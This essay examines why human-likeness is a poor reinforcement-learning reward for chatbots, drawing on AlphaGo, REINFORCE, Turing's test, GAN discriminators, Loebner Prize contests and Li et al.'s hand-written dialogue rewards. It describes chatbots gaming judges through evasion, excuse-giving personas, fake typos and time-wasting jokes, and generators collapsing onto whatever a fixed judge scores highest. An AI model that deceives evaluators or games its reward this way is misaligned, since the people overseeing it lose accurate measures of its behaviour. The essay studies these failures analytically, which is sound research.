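# Why human-like conversation is hard to turn into a reward, and the proxies proposed for it

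## Rewards, value functions and the imitation game

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. It works best when someone can state exactly what earns the reward. In the board game Go, for example, the rules determine who won, and a computer can apply them. Conversation has no rules that determine a winner, so training a machine to talk the way people do requires a proxy, something measurable that stands in for human-likeness, meaning how closely a speaker's replies resemble what people say in the same situation.

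The obvious proxy is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with hidden partners and says which of them is human. Fooling the judge could serve as a reward, much like winning at Go, but conversation has no rules that automatically determine the winner. The test has been hard to use this way, partly because human judges are slow, and since 2016 researchers have tried replacing the judge with hand-written formulas, classifiers, models of human ratings and, more recently, large language models.

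### What a finished game of Go supplies

The standard example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that in October 2015 became the first to defeat a professional player at full-sized Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its central component, a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every legal move in a given position. A language model is a policy in the same sense, with the conversation so far as the position and the possible next words as the moves.

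AlphaGo's first policy imitated people. The team trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, raising the probability of the move the human expert had played in each position. On positions outside its training data, the network predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. But the team wanted a program that won, and a player who copies experts also copies their losing moves.

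So Silver and colleagues added a reward of zero after every move except the last, which earned +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A copy of the imitating network played against earlier versions of itself, and training shifted it towards the moves that had led to wins. The researchers ran 1.28 million games in one day on 50 graphics processors, and nobody had to judge any of them. The new network beat the imitating one in more than 80% of their games.

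A reward that arrives only at the end is not much help at move 60. For that AlphaGo had a value function, which gives the total reward to expect from a given state onwards:

v(s) = E[z | s]

Here z is the final result, and the value is the average of z over games that continue from position s with both sides following the policy. Since z is either +1 or −1, the value is the probability of winning, q, rescaled as v = 2q − 1, so zero means an even game. AlphaGo resigned when its evaluation fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

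Learning this function took some care even with perfect scoring. When the team trained a "value network" on complete human games, the network memorised the games instead of learning to evaluate positions, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. One pass through the resulting network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out to the end many times, and took 15,000 times less computation. Collecting 30 million finished and judged conversations would be much harder than generating these games.

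### How a program learns from a single number

AlphaGo's policy learned from its wins and losses by a method called REINFORCE, which dates from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It is a policy-gradient method: it changes the policy directly, in the direction (the gradient) that raises the expected reward. For a chatbot the recipe is short. The program samples a reply from its own probabilities, and something scores the reply. If the score beats a baseline, typically a running estimate of the score to expect, the program makes that reply more probable. If the score falls short, the program makes it less probable. Each weight w in the network changes by

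Δw = α (r − b) ∂ln p/∂w

where r is the reward, b the baseline, α the size of the step and p the probability the policy gave to the reply it produced. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weight if the reply is to become more likely. The bracket (r − b) settles whether to move that way or the opposite way, and how far.

In an invented example, a program has only two replies to "How old are you?", which are "Twenty-five", with probability 0.20, and "I don't know", with probability 0.80. A single weight sets the odds between them. The program samples "Twenty-five", which scores 0.9 against a baseline of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the update raises the probability of "Twenty-five" from 0.20 to about 0.26. If the score had been 0.1, the probability would have fallen to about 0.15.

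Williams proved that such updates never, on average, point away from higher expected reward. He also covered the case where one reward arrives at the end of a long episode, as in Go. The update then uses the same reward for every step, so it penalizes good moves in lost games along with the bad ones, and these errors take a great many games to average out.

The formula works whether r comes from a rule book, a person or another program. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to dialogue by treating the words of a reply as a sequence of actions and a classifier's score as the reward. But a low score marks a reply as bad without providing a better one, and training will raise the score whether or not the conversation becomes more human.

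### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and replaces it with a game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which. A tries to make C choose wrongly, while B tries to help C. They communicate in typed messages, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't identify anyone by voice. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes A's part. Later in the paper he gives B's part to a man, which is closer to the modern version, where the judge must tell a person from a machine.

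Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Guessing gives 50%, so his prediction could hold even if people still identified the machine more often than not. Bawagan (2021), writing in *Physics World*, describes a 2014 contest that used fooling 30% of the judges as its benchmark. The figure matches Turing's forecast, but he did not offer it as a pass mark. He replaced his opening question with the comparison with the man and the woman, and that was his criterion.

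Turing proposed the game to replace a question he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", not as a way of training anything. In a separate section of the paper, he suggests building a "child-machine" and educating it until it can play the game, partly through rewards and punishments. Whatever came just before a punishment should become less likely to recur, and whatever came just before a reward more likely. This is close to a verbal description of REINFORCE, but the signals come from a teacher and not from the interrogator's verdict. Turing also doubted that they would be enough. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would end up very sore. He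 wanted the teacher to also have a language for giving instructions.

### Predicting what a person said next

Chatbot builders found a richer source of feedback in recorded conversations. The usual alternative to learning from a reward is maximum-likelihood training, in which they collect a very large number of exchanges and adjust the model to raise the probability of the reply the person actually gave. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the message and the words before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per word. The model therefore gets a correction for every word, whereas a reward gives it one number for the whole reply. The first stage of AlphaGo's training worked the same way, with moves instead of words. Maximum likelihood also looks like the right objective if the aim is to resemble people, since it trains the model to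 predict what they say.

In the mid-2010s, researchers complained that the results were dull. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and looked at which replies it scored highest. The scores below are average log-probabilities, so nearer zero means more probable.

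| Message | Top-scoring reply | A more specific reply, further down |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. (−0.86) | I'm going home. (−1.09) |
| What is your name? | I don't know. (−0.91) | My name is Robert. (−1.55) |
| How old are you? | I don't know. (−0.79) | Twenty-five. (−1.64) |

The phrase "I don't know" appeared in 0.45% of the training sentences, which is a lot for one phrase in so varied a collection. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out that the phrase gets a high probability because it is plausible after almost any question. Many specific answers share the remaining probability. Suppose a hundred people are asked "How old are you?", ten say "I don't know", and the other ninety give ages scattered over sixty different values. The most common single reply may well be "I don't know". A program that always outputs the most probable reply would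 then say it every time, whereas a person would say it only sometimes. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) cites a related finding from 2020 that human-written text is on average less probable, word for word, than text generated by language models.

Maximum likelihood itself is probably less to blame for this than the complaint suggested. Li and colleagues kept their trained model and changed only how they chose among its candidate replies. Their best-scoring version on Twitter conversations used a second model, trained in the reverse direction, to estimate how probable the message was given the reply. A question about age is more probable given the reply "Twenty-five" than given "I don't know", which could follow nearly anything. With this extra term, the number of distinct word pairs, as a share of all the words generated, rose from 0.107 to 0.270. The better replies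 had already been in the model's list, but ranked lower. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) also supports this view. It reports that reasonable baseline models gave "I don't know" a higher probability than the real reply for most prompts, but that tuning the models' settings could bring the share of such prompts below 5%.

Likelihood also scores one reply at a time and has no term for what happens afterwards, a weakness that tuning does less to fix. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) includes a simulated conversation in which two agents trained on subtitles got stuck after three turns, repeating variations on "I don't know what you are talking about". A value function could in principle give the first of those replies a low score because of where it leads, but a value function predicts reward, so somebody has to supply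 the reward first.

### Human-like is not the same as helpful or intelligent

A reward for human-likeness would not measure usefulness or intelligence, and it can conflict with both. Turing anticipated this when he considered the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its accuracy in arithmetic. He replied that the machine would make deliberate mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

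Steve Worswick's chatbot Kuki, which runs on more than 350,000 hand-written rules, has won the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest, five times. He told Bawagan that he has to "dumb down" his entry each year. If a judge asks for the population of Norway, answering immediately with the exact figure would reveal that Kuki is a program. It is safer to pause, make a few typos and guess less than 10 million. An assistant that answered this way would be a bad one, so an accurate measure of human-likeness must sometimes give the worse answer the higher score. Worswick doesn't think Kuki's success makes it intelligent, and he says it has no genuine understanding of what people ask it.

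Shieber (1994) explains in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that, on Turing's reasoning, passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so a machine might think and still fail. People can fail too. At the first Loebner contest, in Boston in 1991, where Shieber was a referee, three judges took Cynthia Clay, a human participant whose topic was Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them did so because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. A program trained on those verdicts would have learned to show less knowledge. Five of the ten judges rated the winning program as human. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had entered it under the topic "whimsical conversation", so the judges could attribute its nonsense to whimsy.

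## Why a Turing-test verdict is a poor training signal

Turing-test verdicts are slow to collect and hard to learn from, although they can be used directly as a REINFORCE reward of 1 if the judge picks the program as the human and 0 otherwise. A more serious problem is that the program judges pick most often isn't necessarily the one that talks most like a person.

### What a batch of verdicts costs

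AlphaGo updated its policy after every batch of 128 games of self-play. Judging 128 five-minute conversations would take one judge ten hours and forty minutes, and would also require human partners. At that rate, judging as many conversations as AlphaGo played games, 1.28 million, would take about 107,000 hours, or 51 years for one person working full time.

Hiring more judges produces verdicts sooner but doesn't lower the total cost. *Towards Automatic Multi-Turn Turing Test for Dialog System* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes human interaction as "usually not affordable for large-scale experiments" and adds that the automatic measures researchers used instead agreed only very weakly with human evaluation.

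The verdicts are also noisy. Suppose judges pick a program half the time. In a batch of 128 conversations, chance alone will typically move that share by four or five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% after a change to the program, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,560 conversations with each version, or 260 hours of talk in total. REINFORCE can update the program without such certainty, but it requires many updates.

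Cost is the easiest of these difficulties to remove if one accepts a machine as the judge, but the others remain. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to give the verdict.

### One verdict for a whole conversation

In *Mind vs. Machine*, Christian (2011) describes competing in the 2009 Loebner Prize as one of the hidden humans. In one five-minute conversation he made 1,089 keystrokes, or roughly 200 words, and the whole conversation received a single verdict. AlphaGo also learned from one result per game, but it could play enough games to make up for that.

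A verdict doesn't show which lines decided it, as two older transcripts that Christian quotes illustrate. In 1997, a judge talked fluently with a program called Catherine about the Clintons and the Whitewater affair. While signing off, the judge asked whether it needed water before the next round, and the program responded with gibberish. If that line gave it away, training on a verdict of "machine" would make the program less likely to repeat any of the conversation, including the long stretch that had worked. In 2008, a different program answered a judge's "HI" with "Amen to that" and followed it with a parody of the Lord's Prayer about "our daily bandwidth". Christian thinks this practically settled the matter by the program's second line, so a verdict of "human" would reinforce everything that came later, good or bad.

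Judges can give reasons for their verdicts. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online test of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and found that judges relied mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). A comment such as "too formal" helps narrow down what was wrong with a reply, but someone still has to turn it into a number, and dividing one reward fairly among the words of a reply is itself a research problem.

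### The judge and the human rival

The result of a Turing test depends on the judge, whereas the result of a Go game doesn't depend on who counts the stones. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, judges who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at spotting the machine. The same conversation could therefore earn a reward of 1 from one judge and 0 from another. Christian sorts the Loebner judges into small-talkers, who ask where you are from, and interrogators, who start with word problems and deliberate misspellings. A programmer can anticipate most of a small-talker's questions, so a program that trained only with small-talkers would probably learn little beyond small talk.

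The verdict also depends on the human rival, because the judge compares the two. The human contestants of 2008 were so dull that some judges apologised for boring them. One contestant, asked whether there were too many cars on the road, replied "it's not for me to say". A program can gain votes against a rival like that without getting any better at conversation. Christian spent months preparing for the following year's contest, and in 2009 the four human contestants didn't lose one vote to a program. But the strongest program from 2008 hadn't entered, so the result can't be credited entirely to the humans.

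It is also unclear which people the program should resemble. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on detecting AI-written text, Schnell (2026) argues that there is no single distribution of human writing. A mathematician proving a lemma writes differently from a schoolchild sitting an exam, and the same person writes differently in another genre. Conversation varies in the same way, but a Turing test compares the program only with whoever happens to be at the other keyboard.

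Researchers can control much of this by fixing the pool of judges and human partners, assigning them at random and averaging the results. The program then learns to satisfy that pool, which may be good enough if the researchers chose it well.

### Why the target is 50%

Unlike a Go program, a program that imitates human conversation should not try to win every game. A judge comparing a perfect mimic with a person could only guess, and would pick the mimic as the human half the time. A win rate far above 50% means that the judge can tell the two apart but mislabels them. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reports that judges in one test picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so anyone who reversed their verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time. REINFORCE, given a reward of 1 for every win, would keep pushing the win rate past 50%.

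The target changes when the judge talks to only one partner and must decide whether it is human. Without a rival to compare, judges often mistake people for machines. In the experiment in Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges took the real people for human only 67% of the time. They said the same of GPT-4 54% of the time, and of ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 22% of the time. If half the partners are people and half are machines, the judges' accuracy is

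accuracy = 1/2 + (h − m)/2

where h is the share of people whom the judges call human and m is the share of machine conversations in which they do so. With the figures above, this comes to 72.5% for ELIZA and 56.5% for GPT-4. Jones and Bergen count GPT-4's result as a pass, and it is certainly close, but the machine to match here is one that scores 67%.

The reward could estimate the win rate over a batch and penalise its distance from 50%, which would stop the program from overshooting. But a program could also reach 50% by convincing every judge in half its conversations and none in the rest, and judges who guess at random will give 50% to any program, including ELIZA. Scoring 50% is impressive only against a good judge, so it helps to work out what the best possible judge would do.

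### The ideal judge

Imagine a judge who knows exactly how often people give each reply, and how often the machine does. The judge sees one reply, y, which is equally likely to have come from either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person wrote it is

D(y) = p_human(y) / (p_human(y) + p_machine(y))

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) derived this formula for a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real examples from generated ones. Its method, now known as a GAN, trains a generator to fool the discriminator as both learn. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) used the same formula to evaluate machine-written text.

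The ideal judge answers "human" when D is above 1/2 and "machine" when it is below. For each reply, that means choosing the likelier source and being wrong whenever the less likely one produced it. The judge's overall accuracy depends on how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, which statisticians measure with the total variation distance, or TV. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

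TV = ½ Σ |p_human(y) − p_machine(y)|

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

TV is 0 when the machine gives every reply as often as people do, and 1 when the two have no reply in common. It is also the largest gap h − m that any judge could achieve, which is why the two accuracy formulas look alike. As Schnell points out, a better classifier can't exceed this limit without different evidence, because the reply doesn't contain the information it would need.

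In an invented example, people answer a message in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while a machine picks among the same three replies at random.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Ideal judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Machine before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| D | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% |
| Machine after maximising D | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
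| D once the judge has adapted | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

Before training, TV is half the sum of 0.167, 0.033 and 0.133, or about 0.167, so the ideal judge is right 58% of the time. The judge labels reply A as human and the other two as machine.

Now suppose D becomes the reward and the judge stays the same. A machine that chooses replies at random scores 0.48 on average. One that always gives reply A scores 0.60, the highest possible score, so training will push the machine towards giving only A. A machine that imitated people perfectly, giving A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, would score only 0.52.

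A judge who learns of the change can exploit it, because replies B and C now come only from people, and A is twice as likely to come from the machine as from a person. This judge is right 75% of the time, so the training that raised the reward also made the machine easier to detect.

### Retraining the judge

The obvious remedy is to keep training the judge, or discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this works under ideal conditions. If the discriminator is the best possible one at every step and the generator changes by small enough amounts, the generator ends up matching the data. The discriminator then gives every sample a probability of 1/2 of being real, which is no better than chance. They also warned against training the generator for long against an outdated discriminator, because it may collapse onto too few outputs, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

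Large steps can make things worse. In the example, the adapted judge gives both B and C the top score. If the machine switches to C every time, a judge who adapts again will be right 90% of the time. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain that a generator's best response to any fixed discriminator is to produce only the output that the discriminator scores highest. The discriminator then lowers that output's score, the generator switches to another, and the cycle may never end. When they trained a generator on points drawn from eight clusters arranged in a circle, it moved from cluster to cluster and never covered all eight at once.

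One fix was to train the generator to account for how the discriminator would adapt over its next few updates. In one test, the data contained 1,000 kinds of image, each a different combination of three handwritten digits. With a small discriminator, the generator produced about 31 of the kinds under ordinary training and about 327 when training accounted for the next ten updates. This method requires the exact rule by which the discriminator learns, and nobody has such a rule for a panel of people. Replacing or retraining the panel after every small update would also multiply the cost of using one, which is already too high.

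Human judges may not adapt, because they may never see the problem. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a machine that always answers with the same good sentence. A judge who sees only one answer is no more able to tell the machine from a human than if it were a perfect mimic.

Their experiments showed something similar in practice. They trained a model on 37.3 million pairs of comments and responses from Reddit, then had 20 crowdworkers rate how typical each of 200 replies was, half of them human and half generated. A simple classifier that used only these ratings could tell human replies from the model's 72% of the time. The researchers then lowered the model's "temperature", which makes it choose its most probable words more often, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 54%, so by that measure the model had almost passed. But when they also gave the classifier the probability that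 the model assigned to each reply, its accuracy was about 76%, slightly higher than at the original setting. Each reply had become more typical, but the replies as a group had become less varied. With only 200 replies, the rise from 72% to 76% could be chance, but the gap between 54% and 76% is less likely to be.

### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, is a real case of optimising for the verdict, though programmers did the optimising instead of a learning algorithm. Its founder, Hugh Loebner, required that the contest take place every year and that somebody win a prize each time.

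For the first contest, the organisers used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special expertise in computer science. Each judge talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The organisers had planned for four people and fifteen minutes per conversation, but the rented computers failed. Each contestant chose a single topic, and the rules required natural conversation "without trickery or guile". Each judge then ranked the contestants from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed computers and the supposed people. The program with the best average rank won $1,500.

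On average, the judges correctly ranked both people above all six programs, but they placed programs on the human side of the line eight times. Shieber suspects that the broken computers contributed to these errors. The organisers had told the judges to expect at least two humans. Exactly two were present, so a judge who mistook one of them for a computer had to put a program in the human group. Shieber thinks this may explain one or two of the errors. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that the rule could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

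Shieber's main criticism was that the restrictions had removed the judges' best questions. After the contest he asked Joseph Weintraub, the winner, how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested two methods, both against the rules: typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and asking the same question several times.

Shieber called the winning strategy "PARRY's finesse", after Kenneth Colby's program PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart, because a paranoid patient might well ignore the question or change the subject. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, answered with a parody, a model of an autistic patient that never responded and therefore ran on a typewriter with no computer attached. In terms of the formula, a designer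 who can't bring p_machine closer to ordinary conversation can choose a persona for which p_human is already close to p_machine.

Shieber compared the Loebner Prize to an imaginary contest for human-powered flight, held every year from 1492. The first winner has large springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so the next year's contestants build bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress. Weintraub won the Loebner Prize again in 1992, this time under the topic "men vs. women". Shieber wanted to replace the contest with an occasional award for genuine discoveries, chosen by a committee of experts. A learning algorithm can get stuck in the same way as the flight contestants, at a local optimum, where the small changes that raise its score only improve the springs.

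The later winners mostly support his diagnosis. Christian reports that the programmers kept large archives of test conversations and analysed them statistically, to learn how to steer a judge away from a program's weak points. This was policy improvement by hand, and it turned up several reliable tactics:

- Richard Wallace, whose chatbot ALICE won in 2000, 2001 and 2004, found that most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that each reply depends only on the remark before it. A program without a memory does best if it keeps the talk casual.
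- Weintraub's program, and many after it, inserted fake typing errors.
- A program in 1996 asked the judge for a joke. When the judge declined, it told a long one of its own and then started another, using up three minutes.

The organisers later blocked the joke tactic by transmitting every keystroke as the contestant typed it, so that judges could interrupt. A rule change like this corrects the reward after someone has found a way to exploit it, and it works against one tactic at a time.

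By 2008, the format was closer to Turing's. Each judge talked to a person and a program for five minutes each and had to say which was which. The twelve judges picked the program over the person five times, and three of those votes went to Elbot, made by Artificial Solutions. A fourth vote would have given Elbot 33%, above the 30% in Turing's forecast, and newspapers could have reported that a machine had passed the Turing test. But with twelve judges, a program whose true rate of fooling them is 25% will get four or more votes about 35% of the time by luck.

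### Eugene Goostman

In 2014, at a separate contest, a program called Eugene Goostman passed the 30% mark when about a third of the judges took it for human. Its programmers, Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. This persona could excuse the program's failings, as PARRY's persona of a patient had. Bawagan notes that judges could attribute its grammar mistakes to the boy's English and its ignorance to his age.

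Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* includes a conversation in which the program evaded questions from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. When he asked which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest, it replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "something between 2 and 4" and suggested three. It gave two for a millipede, but added that "Chernobyl mutants" might have up to five. When Aaronson asked for a straightforward answer on how many legs an ant has, it repeated its camel answer word for word.

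The article concludes that the way to win is to deceive, mostly by not answering questions. The computer scientist Hector Levesque made a similar complaint in 2014. According to Bawagan, Levesque believes the test makes deception the goal and so encourages "cheap tricks" over research into real intelligence.

Both are objections to the Turing test as a measure of intelligence. A test of human-likeness has to allow some deception, since a machine can't imitate a person while admitting to being a machine. But people rarely give answers like Eugene's. Nearly anyone, including a 13-year-old with limited English, can say that a camel has four legs, so an ideal judge would give Eugene's reply a very low D. The 2014 judges often didn't, as they had only a few minutes each and a plausible excuse for every oddity. If their verdicts had been the reward, training would have reinforced the use of such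 excuses.

### The case for a longer, tougher test

Defenders of the Turing test can reply that these contests were much easier than the test Turing had in mind. Aaronson needed only a handful of questions to expose Eugene, and even according to the *Scientific American* article, the contest's judges would soon have found it out with more time. Even Shieber, who thought the Loebner Prize pointless, accepted Turing's original test for the sake of argument and objected that the organisers had restricted it. Turing chose conversation because an interrogator can raise almost any subject, and the rules about topics and trickery removed that freedom.

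The mathematics supports the defenders. Schnell compares a judge who can only read a finished text with one who can choose each question based on the previous answers. The second judge can still use a fixed list of questions, so being able to adapt can't make the best possible interrogation less informative, and may make it far more informative. The judge can follow up on a surprising answer and drop a subject that isn't revealing anything.

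Longer conversations also make machines easier to catch. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that even when human and machine sentences have nearly the same distribution, the total variation distance between whole collections of them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. In the example with three possible replies, a judge who saw one reply could identify the machine that chose at random with at most 58% accuracy. With ten independent replies, the best accuracy would be about 72%, and with fifty it would be about 91%. For the machine that always said A, five replies would be enough for 98%. In real conversations, each reply depends on the ones before it, so these figures don't apply exactly, but the judge can also check whether the replies are consistent. Christian, writing in Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?*, recalls a chatbot that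 was "happily married" at one point and "still looking for love" at another. He thinks machines would easily win a five-second test and people would easily win a five-hour one.

The last Loebner contests with judges moved some way in this direction. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was new, explains that four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, for a total of 100 minutes per program. A program had to fool half the judges to win the silver prize. The post argues that the adversarial format made an enormous difference, because a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. The selection round had only 20 prepared questions and no follow-up, and the post predicts that a suitably trained GPT-4 could probably have answered them like a person. According to the post, Worswick's Kuki, which won the lesser bronze prize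 in 2018, was nowhere near silver.

Giving judges more time doesn't ensure that they will detect a machine. Epstein, who organised the first Loebner contest, once corresponded for four months with someone he had met online without realising it was a chatbot. He had far more than five hours, but he wasn't testing whether his correspondent was human. Extra time is useful only if judges know what to look for and are trying to find it, which fits Jones and Bergen's finding that judges with more knowledge and practice tended to be more accurate.

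I find little to fault in this defence of the test as an argument about measurement, but a tougher interrogation makes a worse training signal in other respects. At 25 minutes each, a batch of 128 conversations takes 53 hours. Verdicts from small panels are also noisy, however long the conversations last. A perfect mimic, which each judge would pick as the human half the time, would still fool fewer than two of four judges in 31% of contests.

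A verdict also gives no training signal if an expert unmasks the program every time, because every reward is 0, the baseline settles at 0, and REINFORCE stops updating the program. Goodfellow and colleagues had a similar problem early in training, when the discriminator could reject the generator's crude outputs so confidently that the generator had too little signal to learn from. They solved it by changing the formula used to train the generator, but that fix requires a graded score, which their discriminator produced and a Turing-test verdict does not provide. AlphaGo avoided the problem by playing against earlier versions of itself, which were weak enough for it to beat some of the time. A conversation program could likewise start with lenient judges and move on to experts as it improved, but lenient judges reward it for changing the subject.

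## Rewards written by hand: ease of answering, informativeness and coherence

The simplest way to do without a judge is to write down what makes a good conversation and have a program check for it. Jiwei Li and colleagues tried this in 2016 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, the paper with the two agents that got stuck on "I don't know what you are talking about". They scored each reply on three properties that a program can calculate: how easy it is to answer, whether it adds something new and whether it makes sense in context.

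### The three formulas

Ease of answering is hard to measure directly, so the researchers measured its opposite. They listed eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and used an ordinary maximum-likelihood model to estimate how probable each one would be as the next line. The reward for a reply a is

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/N_s) log p(s | a)

where s runs through the eight dull responses and N_s is the number of words in s. The less likely a reply is to provoke a dull response, the higher r₁ is. Eight phrases can't cover every dull response, but the researchers expected a model that avoided provoking these to avoid provoking similar ones too.

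The second reward, for informativeness, discourages speakers from repeating themselves:

r₂ = −log cos(h_c, h_a)

Here c is the speaker's own previous turn, and the network represents the two turns as lists of numbers, h_c and h_a. If the lists are identical, their cosine is 1 and the reward is zero. The reward grows as the lists become less similar.

Nonsense could do well on both of these, so the third reward is for coherence:

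r₃ = (1/N_a) log p(a | c, m) + (1/N_m) log p_back(m | a)

The message that the reply answers is m. The first term measures how probable the reply is in context. The second, from a reverse model like the one that Li's team had used in 2015, measures how probable the message is given the reply. The total gives coherence half the weight:

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

In one of the paper's simulated conversations, A asks "How old are you?", B answers "I'm 16" and A says "16?" The table gives invented scores for three possible replies from B, with r₃ written as the sum of its two terms. The first reply is the model's output before reinforcement learning.

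| B's next reply | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know what you are talking about. | 1.0 | 0.92 | −0.8 − 3.0 = −3.8 | −1.42 |
| I'm 16. | 2.0 | 0 | −1.2 − 1.5 = −2.7 | −0.85 |
| Yes. Why are you asking? | 2.4 | 0.69 | −1.3 − 1.4 = −2.7 | −0.58 |

The dull reply is the most probable of the three, at −0.8 per word, but it scores worst, mainly because the reverse model gives "16?" a low probability of being the message before it. The repeated "I'm 16" is as coherent as the question but adds nothing new.

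Only the coherence reward compares the reply with what people tend to say. Even so, a perfect mimic of human conversation would not get the highest score, which is also true when the judge never adapts.

### Two copies in conversation

Li's team trained the model in stages, following AlphaGo's example. They first trained it by maximum likelihood on about 80 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. They then used REINFORCE with a coherence score as the only reward, so that the model would give fewer dull replies at the start of the final stage.

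In the final stage, two copies of the model talked to each other. The program gave the first copy a message from the subtitles, passed its reply to the second, and so on. It calculated a reward for each reply and added up the rewards for the conversation. REINFORCE then applied this total to every reply, so a reply that led to a dead end could get a lower reward because of the replies that followed.

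The conversations were short, growing from two turns to at most five, with five candidate replies at each step. Even five turns with five choices each allow 3,125 different conversations. The team also chose favourable openings, keeping the 800,000 of 10 million messages that were least likely to get the response "I don't know what you are talking about".

### What improved and what didn't

The researchers compared the result with the maximum-likelihood model and with their 2015 method of reranking that model's replies.

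| | Maximum likelihood | 2015 method | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns before a simulated conversation failed | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct words, as a share of all words | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Distinct word pairs, as a share of all words | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

The gain in length shows that training reduced dull phrases and repetition, but not that the conversations were otherwise better. A conversation counted as over when an agent used one of eight dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same agent shared more than 80% of their words. These are nearly the same faults that r₁ and r₂ penalise.

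BLEU measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with the one a person gave. It is a poor measure for conversation, where many replies can be good, but it is the only row that compares the systems with people. The three rewards lowered BLEU relative to the 2015 method. The researchers expected this because they had stopped training the model to predict the next line.

Human judges provided more independent evidence. Three crowdworkers compared each pair of outputs from the new system and the 2015 method. On the general quality of single replies, the new system won 40% of the time and lost 36%, which was not a significant gain. On ease of answering, it won 52% and lost 23%. When judges read five-turn conversations between two copies of the same system, the new system won 72% and lost 12%. This pattern fits a reward designed for the long run. However, the judges chose the better conversation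 without being asked which seemed more human, and no person took part in the conversations they read.

### More questions than people ask

The trained system tended to end its turns with a question. When asked for its full name, it replied, "What's yours?" Asking a question is an easy way to keep a conversation going, and later experiments showed how much this behavior can differ from what people do.

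*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tested chatbots whose rate of asking questions could be set in advance. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 versions. In the human conversations used for training, 28.8% of turns contained a question, but the version people found most engaging asked one in 65.7% of its turns. The best versions scored close to humans on engagingness, but none did on humanness. Even when a version asked questions in 99.5% of its turns, only 11.9% of crowdworkers said it asked too many. A reward for engagement could therefore push a program to ask questions far more often than humans do, with few users objecting.

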